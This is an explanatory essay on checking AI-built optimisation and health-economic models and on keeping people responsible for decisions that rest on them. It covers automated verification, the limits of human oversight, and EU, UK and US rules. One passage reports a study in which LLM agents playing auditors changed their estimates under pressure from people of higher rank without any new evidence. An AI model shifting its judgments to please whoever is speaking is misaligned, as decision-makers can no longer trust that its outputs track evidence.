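*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an optimisation model against its written description without an expert. Judging a whole model is hard for an LLM because all the parts interact. An LLM does better with small questions about actual numbers, so VeriSimpl uses the solver to produce them.

In one example, a timber company can store up to 200,000 units, but the code wrongly divides this by 10,000 and limits the company to 20. For each constraint, the solver looks for a case that satisfies it with room to spare, one exactly at the limit, and one that breaks it, such as inventories of 19, 20 and 21. The LLM then judges from the original description whether each case is allowed. The description gives no reason to forbid an inventory of 21, so the code fails the check.

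Another check tests how the result is calculated. After the solver finds the best plan, VeriSimpl hides one value, such as the total profit, and has the LLM work it out from the other values and the description. The faulty timber program charged the same storage costs several times, so its profit didn't match the LLM's figure. VeriSimpl also has the LLM try to work out the whole solution with every value hidden, which is much harder. It scores up to ten versions of the model this way and keeps the best.

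Across four benchmarks, average accuracy was 65.5% with GPT-4o, compared with 56.6% when GPT-4o simply wrote the program. With DeepSeek's R1, the figures were 72.8% and 62.5%. Both LLMs are now old, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes to begin with.

An organisation deciding which models to send to an expert needs to know how often the models that pass every check are correct. On average, 91.5% of these were correct with GPT-4o and 78.5% with R1. But most correct models failed at least one check. On a set of 96 industrial problems, the percentages for GPT-4o imply that 44 models were correct, but only 12 passed every check, and 10 of those were correct. An organisation that sent the other 84 to an expert would have an eighth fewer models to review and would still use two wrong ones.

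Some wrong models pass because the LLM misreads the description the same way when it writes the model and when it checks it. In a shift-scheduling problem, for example, it misunderstood "start time" both times. Abdul Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that the checks don't cover anything in the description that the model omits, because the solver can only produce questions about constraints and variables already in the model. VeriSimpl could therefore miss the reserve contract even if the authority's memo mentioned it.

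Health economists have tried automating a different kind of check. NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025) contains 14 tests, each pairing a change to an input with the expected result. If mortality is set to zero, nobody in the model should die. If every health state is given a value of zero, the model should produce no quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life.

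In *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*, Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues ran 13 tests from this checklist on a spreadsheet model of two asthma treatments. A program changed the inputs, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the new results were as expected. The spreadsheet model passed 12 tests. It failed the other because the user hadn't set all the default health values to zero, and passed once the user did.

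The result is encouraging but is a poor measure of how many errors the LLM would find, because the asthma model had already passed NICE's own quality checks. A system that answered "pass" every time would have been right on the same 12 tests. The failed test is some evidence that o4-mini did more than that. To measure detection, researchers would have to plant errors in models and count how many the LLM finds, as Panko did with students.

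The checklist also covers only numbers and logic, so none of its tests would reveal that a model compares the wrong treatments. The two-option stockpile model would easily pass similar tests. For instance, if effectiveness is zero, buying the stockpile should cost 40 million more than not buying it, and it does (100 million against 60 million).

Automated checks are best at finding code that doesn't match the specification, which describes what the model should contain and do. They are much worse at finding errors in the specification itself.

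| Error | Example from the stockpile | Can automated checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't match the specification | The code adds the vaccine's price twice | Usually, by trying simple or extreme inputs |
| The LLM misreads the memo | It treats the contract's later payment of 50 million as due even without an outbreak | Not reliably, if the same LLM does the checking |
| The model omits something in the memo | The memo mentions the contract, but the model doesn't include it | Only with a separate check for omissions |
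| The memo itself is incomplete | Nobody told the LLM about the contract | No, unless the system asks about other options |

A test in NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) suggests that errors in code may be the smaller problem. The company Estima Scientific gave an AI tool an outline and input data for a published NICE model about medicines that can cause dependence. The tool wrote 1,500 lines of code, and a line-by-line human check found three errors. Yet total costs and QALYs differed from those in the published model by 23% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% with the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7.

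Estima attributed most of the difference to assumptions and modelling approaches rather than to the code, so correcting the three coding errors would have left most of the gap. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness stayed the same, but NICE warns that differences of this size could matter in other cases. The tool's written report stated its assumptions clearly, so an economist could have questioned them without reading the code. Where the two models differ, the original isn't necessarily right.

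### Domain knowledge and coding skill

If a program can check the code, perhaps someone who knows the subject can check the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports part of this argument. An LLM read the transcripts of the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier and rated how expert each user seemed at their particular task. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and caught a case it mishandled.

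Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. A session counted as a verified success if the user appeared to achieve their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of task, estimated value, month and subject, and users with similar occupations. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

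Being a programmer by profession mattered much less than task expertise. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Most of the benefit of task expertise appeared between the novice and intermediate levels, so a health authority may not need its most senior vaccine specialist to direct the agent.

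The evidence applies fairly well to turning a clear specification into code. A procurement officer who knows what the model should do probably doesn't need a programmer. The evidence applies less well to deciding what the model should do, because modelling is a different skill from coding. When the task is to build a decision model, "expertise at the task" could mean knowing about vaccines, knowing about models or both, and the study doesn't separate them. Knowing the subject didn't prevent modelling mistakes among the professionals who built circular models of which employees would leave, since they all knew what leaving a job means.

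The measure of success also suits decision models poorly, because Anthropic could not observe what happened after a session ended. If an official asked for a stockpile model, saw its tests pass and thanked Claude, the session could count as a verified success even if the model still left out the reserve contract. The LLM also judged success from the same transcript it used to infer expertise, which it based partly on how often the user corrected Claude, so users may look more expert in sessions that go well.

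### What NICE recommends

NICE's early principles for AI-built health models come closest to the view that review should scale with risk. NICE published the 19 principles in October 2025, after a literature review, the tests described above and three workshops. They include using AI only where it adds demonstrable value, keeping clear accountability for its output, documenting the work so that others can reproduce it, and checking all output rigorously.

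NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) calls for human oversight at critical stages, such as designing the conceptual model and interpreting the results. The amount of oversight should depend on the risk and on how people will use the model, an approach NICE takes from the US Food and Drug Administration. Reviewers' expertise should suit the stage, so a reviewer may be a clinician, an epidemiologist or a data scientist instead of a health economist. Companies should also consider submitting a conventional model alongside the AI-assisted one at first. This would make the two easy to compare but would use up much of the time that AI saves.

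The third view could become more persuasive under these principles. NICE expects that scrutiny may change as AI tools mature, and wants agencies to define in advance when it can change. It also recommends comparing AI's accuracy with typical human error rates as well as with an ideal. This is sensible, given how many errors Radeva and colleagues found in models built by specialists.

These principles are advice from an innovation team, and NICE has said that they don't indicate its future position. In February 2026, *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) still listed two earlier documents, a position statement and a statement of intent, as NICE's current guidance. The position statement requires AI to augment human involvement rather than replace it, which rules out full automation but doesn't specify how much modelling review is enough.

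Expert modellers may need some training before they can review AI-built models well. Of the 46 people who answered a survey before the first workshop, 54% were expert health economists, but 74% of all respondents had little or no familiarity with using generative AI in health economics. Workshop participants worried that junior economists would lose the chance to learn if AI took over basic modelling. That could leave fewer people able to review models in ten years.

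### When a review is worth its cost

The three views partly reflect different guesses about the same few quantities. A simple rule, which is only an illustration and not an established standard, makes those guesses explicit. Review pays when

(chance of a decision-changing error) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (loss avoided) > cost of review and delay.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stockpile model is missing a better option, and a reviewer would notice the omission half the time. If the missing option is the reserve contract, which would save 8 million compared with the stockpile, the review is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 million = 0.4 million on average. That would easily cover a few weeks of a modeller's time.

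Delaying the purchase could cost more than the modeller does. Suppose the outbreak probability of 0.2 covers one year, the risk is the same every week, and the authority has no protection until it buys. The stockpile would reduce expected losses by 48 million over the year, or about 0.92 million a week. A one-week delay would then cost more than twice what the review is worth. The review causes no delay if the modeller does it while officials are still negotiating the price.

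The authority can't know the 8 million before someone finds the contract, but it can set an upper limit. The best option it knows of is expected to cost 52 million, so no alternative can save more than that unless it makes money. With the same probabilities, looking for a missing option is worth at most 2.6 million. If the decision's total cost were 20,000, the limit would be 1,000, and a full expert review would rarely make sense.

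The loss should cover every use of the model. An error that costs 50 per case adds up to 5 million over 100,000 cases, so a review would be worth 250,000 with the same probabilities. A bank or welfare agency that graded risk one case at a time could miss this total.

Researchers have measured parts of the rule, but not the parts that matter most here:

| Quantity | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
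|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decision-changing error | How often models contain errors | How often those errors change the decision |
| Chance the reviewer catches it | 63% of planted spreadsheet errors, for students working alone | How often expert modellers notice a missing option |
| Loss avoided | The difference in cost between options that are already in a model | The savings from options nobody has thought of |
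| Cost of review and delay | Total working time in a few projects | The time spent on review, and the harm from waiting |

Many model errors may not change the decision. Radeva and colleagues found that eight of the 41 appraisals had errors notable enough to appear in NICE's final document, and all eight medicines still received a positive recommendation. NICE may have corrected for the errors before it decided, so this doesn't prove they were harmless. In *Analysis of health economics assessment reports for pharmaceuticals in France*, assessors reported only four programming errors in 19 models, but three of the four raised important concerns about method.

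Given the fault-tree results, the 0.5 probability of catching the missing option may be too high for a modeller who only reads the stockpile model. One who also talks to the procurement staff has a much better chance, so the probability depends on what the reviewer does as well as on their expertise. A reviewer who reads the agent's arguments first may also defer to them, as the Greenfields analysts did.

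An organisation that runs automated checks first should count only the errors those checks miss. Suppose the chance of a decision-changing error is 10%, made up of 6% for errors in the code and 4% for errors in the specification. If automated checks catch five-sixths of the code errors and none of the specification errors, the remaining chance is 5%, with 1% for code and 4% for the specification. An expert who then spends the whole review rereading code would address only a fifth of the remaining risk.

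### Where review does most good

The best time for a modeller to get involved is probably before the LLM writes any code, when officials are settling the options, the objective and what the model should predict. These can still be changed with very little effort at this stage, and modellers in both sets of interviews placed much of the important work here. For the stockpile, an hour with the procurement staff before coding starts could be more useful than a week with the finished spreadsheet.

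An early review can't catch every problem. Customers in the interviews often remembered a constraint only when they saw a solution that broke it, and in the study of eye records, good plans sometimes led to bad code. The modeller should therefore return when there is a first result and review it with the people who would have to carry it out. Automated checks can handle much of the work between the two reviews and run again whenever someone changes the model.

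Research on AI agents gives this pattern some support. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found it most efficient to group an agent's tasks together, with human input at the start and the end. That finding concerns efficiency, not how well people catch errors. To test error-catching directly, researchers could give modellers the same number of hours at different stages of similar projects, then count how many serious mistakes reached the decision-maker.

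## How responsibility is kept with people

Even with good reviews, some mistakes will reach the decision-maker. If the health authority buys the stockpile and later learns about the reserve contract, someone will have to explain why it chose an option whose expected cost was 8 million higher. An LLM could draft that explanation, but it can't resign, pay compensation or lose an election over the mistake.

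### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. The LLM that built the stockpile model, the person who wrote the memo and the official who signed the order all contributed to the purchase. People deserve blame only if they also did something wrong and had a fair chance to avoid it. An official with no reason to suspect that another option existed may deserve no blame. Where the law makes an authority liable for an employee's mistake, a court can order the authority to pay even if the employee pays nothing. The decision-maker's role carries a duty to give reasons, even when a decision turns out well.

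Suppose an official follows an LLM's recommendation to make a purchase in case of an outbreak. If the official received only the recommendation, they may only be able to say that the LLM recommended it, which is a cause of the purchase but not a reason for it. If they also have the decision model, they can explain that buying had a lower expected cost than doing nothing, given a 0.2 probability of an outbreak. An auditor or a journalist can then dispute the 0.2. An inspectable model can therefore help officials give reasons for their decisions even if they are bad at finding its faults.

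### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns can behave in ways neither could have predicted. If blame requires control, neither the maker nor the operator deserves blame, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

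Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several kinds of responsibility gap. There may be no one to blame, people may be unable to explain their actions to one another, officials may be unable to explain decisions to the public, and engineers may not recognise that preventing harm is their job. An authority that acts on a model's recommendation without being given reasons for it risks leaving the public without an explanation, even if it is clear who would be liable for a mistake.

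Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that learning machines create a responsibility gap, since people still choose to build and use them. Their argument is fairly strong for decision models, because officials can read the finished code before they act on it, and the code doesn't change by itself. Officials therefore have less excuse than someone operating a machine that rewrites its own rules, especially if they had the time and skill to find a fault in the code.

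### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018, using a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its behaviour. For a decision model, that person must also be able to change the model or refuse to use it.

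A manager could understand every line of the earlier child-welfare model and have full authority to change it, yet the model could still fail the tracking condition. The agency wants to find children who would be at risk without help, but because of decision dependency, the model responds partly to what the agency used to do. The stockpile model fails in a different way, because the authority wants cheap protection but the model can't respond to a cheaper offer that it doesn't contain.

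An LLM may also respond to who is speaking rather than to their reasons. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), LLMs played a senior associate at an audit firm. In one case, a company had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2.0 million. After the LLM gave its own estimate, someone told it the figure was too high or too low but offered no new evidence. Across 12 model settings, LLMs changed their estimates when the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer from another firm objected, but most did not when the client's chief financial officer did. Some moved only towards the more cautious figure. The LLMs moved less when the request came with a career benefit, which they described as a threat to their independence.

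The cases had no correct estimate, so the experiment shows that the estimates changed but not whether the changes were errors. A partner's comment is also a legitimate part of a review. But a decision model that changes because of a director's tone doesn't satisfy the tracking condition. If a director remarks that an outbreak probability of 0.2 "seems high" and the LLM lowers it to 0.15 in response, the two-option stockpile model switches from buying to not buying. Wang recommends allowing revisions only for new evidence and deciding deliberately who may challenge the agent.

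Tracing can fail even when every necessary skill exists somewhere in the organisation. The modeller may understand the formulas, the procurement officer may know the market, and the chief executive may be the only one who can approve the purchase. If they never talk, nobody who understands the model can stop the purchase. The chief executive can fix this without reading Python, but they need to know that the model compares only two options and which assumptions could reverse the result, and they need enough time to send it back.

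People can also be responsible for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having driven after drinking. Similarly, a director who gives staff one afternoon to check a model can't fairly put all the blame on whoever checked it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments have tried to keep people responsible by requiring a person to oversee the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that require this and concluded that the policies can make matters worse.

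Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. Another 14 stress that staff may use their discretion, but people often override algorithms when they shouldn't and follow them when they should override. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They generally want overseers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and not depend on it too heavily. But overseers in courts and welfare agencies can usually disagree already, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces overreliance without eliminating it.

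Green sees a contradiction in rules that require human oversight of algorithms. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. If staff can't do it, the rules leave the errors in place while reassuring people who were worried about them.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. This reasoning is contradictory. Judges have no reason to consider a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough.

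Better oversight wouldn't answer all of Green's objections. If a government shouldn't use facial recognition to monitor a city at all, having a person correct the software's errors only makes the practice easier to defend.

### The experiment with risk scores

Green and Chen tested some of these assumptions about overseers in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In March 2019, 1,156 online workers estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. Some had no help, and others saw an algorithm's prediction presented in one of five ways.

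The score for each estimate was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 40% therefore scored 0.64 if the event happened and 0.84 if it didn't.

| Help | Average score, defendants | Average score, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The algorithm's prediction after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
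| The algorithm's prediction, with the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The algorithm usually made people more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the algorithm. Learning the outcomes made them less accurate, apparently because they saw that each outcome was either yes or no and began to give more extreme estimates.

People were also poor judges of both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. More confident people did not do better in any of the ten combinations of task and presentation, and people who rated the algorithm as more accurate had not seen better predictions from it. When the algorithm's predictions were better, people relied on it more in only one combination and less in three.

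People's responses to the algorithm also showed racial bias. When its prediction was higher than people's usual estimate, those who were simply shown it moved 50% of the way towards it for black defendants and 12% for white ones. For example, if people would have put the risk at 30% without help and the algorithm put it at 50%, their final estimate would be 40% for a black defendant and about 32% for a white one. When people made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, the racial gap in its influence fell from 38 percentage points to 7.

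These results support Green's doubts about oversight, but the task was a harsh test. About 32% of the defendants violated the terms of their release, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.78, matching the best group. With outcomes this hard to predict, 40 cases are too few to judge anyone's accuracy reliably, and most participants never learned the outcomes. The algorithm was also the same for everyone, so one person saw better predictions than another mainly by luck. Judges and loan officers might do better, although judges seldom learn what a detained defendant would have done. Green also cites a study of the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff did override many of the algorithm's errors.

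The experiment is better evidence about caseworkers who use risk scores than about a board with weeks to review a single large decision.

### Moral crumple zones

Making an overseer responsible for a system they can't control may mainly protect other people. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

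One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who had spent most of the flight monitoring it suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on how automation had left them with little practice.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The chief of police and the companies that made the system blamed the investigation, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

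Ordinary models can produce the same pattern. In 2012, Britain's Department for Transport cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after finding mistakes in how it had calculated the financial guarantees it wanted from bidders. It suspended three officials. An inquiry led by Sam Laidlaw later found much wider problems, including weak governance and quality assurance.

An inspectable model could make this unfairness worse. A supplier that hands over 1,500 lines of code can later claim that the official had everything needed to find the mistake. That claim is reasonable only if the official also had the time and skill to find the mistake and the authority to act on it. Fear of blame could also make an official follow a recommendation they doubt, like the judge in the earlier example.

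### Moving responsibility upwards

Green opposes letting government algorithms run unsupervised and instead proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency would explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and why this algorithm is trustworthy. If the plan relies on people to oversee the algorithm, the agency would need evidence that they can, first from experiments with members of the public and then from experiments with the staff who will do the job. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council approves it.

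Under this scheme, the need for individual judgement limits how much an algorithm may do. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that follow fixed rules. People would still make the decisions that require a lot of discretion, and they would use an algorithm for these only if research showed that it helped them.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, which is the best answer to the problem of crumple zones. It works better for a risk score that caseworkers will use thousands of times than for a one-off stockpile model, because nobody can run trials of a model that an LLM wrote last week for a decision due next month. An authority could instead test its process by giving its staff older AI-built models with known faults and counting how many of the faults they find. An elected body could also become another rubber stamp if its members can't understand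 the agency's case, so its approval needs evidence behind it too.

Another response is to put duties on those who build AI systems. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer when defective software injures them or damages their property. It doesn't cover an authority whose only loss is the 8 million it overspent, so the authority would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

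### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on oversight. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such a system, called deployers, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement partly addresses the worry about crumple zones, because a deployer that appoints an overseer without authority violates it.

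These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits or credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff, so organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

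The stockpile model would probably fall outside Article 14, since Annex III mainly lists systems that affect individuals' rights and opportunities. It may not count as an AI system either. The Act's recitals exclude software that runs on rules defined solely by natural persons, and it is unclear how that applies when an LLM wrote the rules and a person approved them.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, which Green quotes, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture".

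The EU's Court of Justice has made the rule harder to avoid. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the lender would be unable to explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so. By the same reasoning, a child-welfare score that screeners nearly always follow could count as a decision even though a person makes the final choice.

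In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a woman had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, so under EU law handing over a model doesn't by itself satisfy the duty to explain it. The court suggested that the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a sensitivity analysis for one person.

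Rules for expert evidence place more responsibility on the organisation that submits a model. NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) holds a drug company accountable for everything in its submission, including whatever an AI system wrote. The company must declare its use of AI, justify the method, and report what people contributed, what risks it found and how it dealt with them. It should also validate the work and present the results. If a more explainable method would be robust enough, the company should present that method first. NICE expects "a capable and informed human in the loop" but doesn't specify who must approve the model.

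In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model approval, known as SR 11-7, that influenced how banks around the world manage models. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank needs to check the version in force, but the 2011 text is still a useful pattern. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which is criticism from informed people who have the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. People who neither built nor use the model should generally validate it. The board and senior management are responsible for the overall system, and the documentation must be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works. A bank has the same duties for models it buys from a supplier.

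The UK government's Aqua Book, first published in 2015, grew out of a review that followed the West Coast failure. It separates three roles. The commissioner needs the analysis, the analyst produces it, and the analytical assurer checks that it has had suitable quality assurance. The commissioner must understand the model's limits and uncertainties well enough to use it properly. The review recommended that every business-critical model in government have one named senior owner, who confirms that its use is appropriate.

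| Rule | Who must understand the model | Who approves it | What they must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Overseers whom the deployer appoints | The provider declares that the system complies | Technical documentation and logs of its operation |
| GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | Anyone who reviews a contested decision | A person with real power to change the decision, unless an exception applies | Enough to explain how personal data led to the result |
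| NICE position statement | A capable and informed person at the submitting organisation | The submitting organisation, which stays accountable | The use of AI, reasons for it, human input, validation and risks |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Developers, users and independent validators | Senior management, under a policy from the board | Assumptions, limits, validation results and a list of all models |
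| Aqua Book | The analyst in detail, and the commissioner well enough to use it | The commissioner or a named senior owner | Assumptions, uncertainties and quality checks |

The bank guidance and the Aqua Book suit AI-built decision models best, because they apply to a model no matter who or what wrote it. But both are guidance for particular institutions, so a charity or a private hospital could ignore them.

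### Duties for one AI-built model

An authority could combine these rules by naming one person for each role before anyone uses an LLM. The commissioner might be the director of emergency planning, and the decision-maker might be the chief executive. The modeller is whoever directs the LLM, even if they have never built a model before. In a small organisation, one person can hold two of these roles, but the reviewer must not be the modeller or report to them.

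| Role | Duty | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Set the question and objective, ask procurement staff and others for options, and allow time for review | Who they asked, which options they dropped and why |
| Modeller | Direct the LLM, check its work and be able to explain every assumption | The LLM's version, the prompts, the source of each number and the alternatives tried |
| Independent reviewer | Test the model and the list of options, with the power to delay approval | Each objection and what happened to it |
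| Decision-maker | Accept, reject or return the model, and give reasons for the final choice | The reasons in their own words, and the assumptions they chose to accept |
| AI supplier | Disclose known weaknesses, report new ones and give notice of changes to the LLM | Test results, versions and reported faults |

For the reserve contract, the commissioner's duty matters most, because the people who know about such offers work outside the modelling team. The commissioner should also decide at the start whether the model needs an expert reviewer, based on the stakes and the model's influence, so that the choice doesn't depend on how much time is left before the deadline.

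Both the modeller and the reviewer should record a reason for each change to the model. The entry "Probability lowered to 0.15 after the director's comment" would alert the chief executive to a problem that is not visible in the finished spreadsheet. New surveillance data would be an acceptable reason for the same change.

The chief executive's statement can be short, but an LLM shouldn't write it. In it, the chief executive could explain that the stockpile costs less on average than doing nothing unless the outbreak probability is below one in six, and that the procurement team looked for other ways to obtain vaccine. If the chief executive can't truthfully write the last part, they will know before signing that the model has a gap.

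The supplier's duties are narrower. It can't know which vaccine contracts are on offer, so it shouldn't be held responsible for missing an option that nobody mentioned, but it should be if it concealed tests in which its LLM often dropped options that were in the source text. The authority needs to put this in its contract with the supplier, along with access to the old version of the LLM for long enough to investigate a mistake.

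Suppose the authority buys the stockpile and the offer of a reserve contract comes to light a month later. If procurement staff had told the commissioner about the offer and the commissioner forgot to pass it on, the commissioner deserves most of the blame. If the offer was in the memo and the LLM left it out of the model, the modeller and the reviewer should have checked the model against the memo. If the manufacturer first made the offer a week after the purchase, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. In all three cases, the chief executive still has to explain the decision to the public, and the records would show which case occurred.
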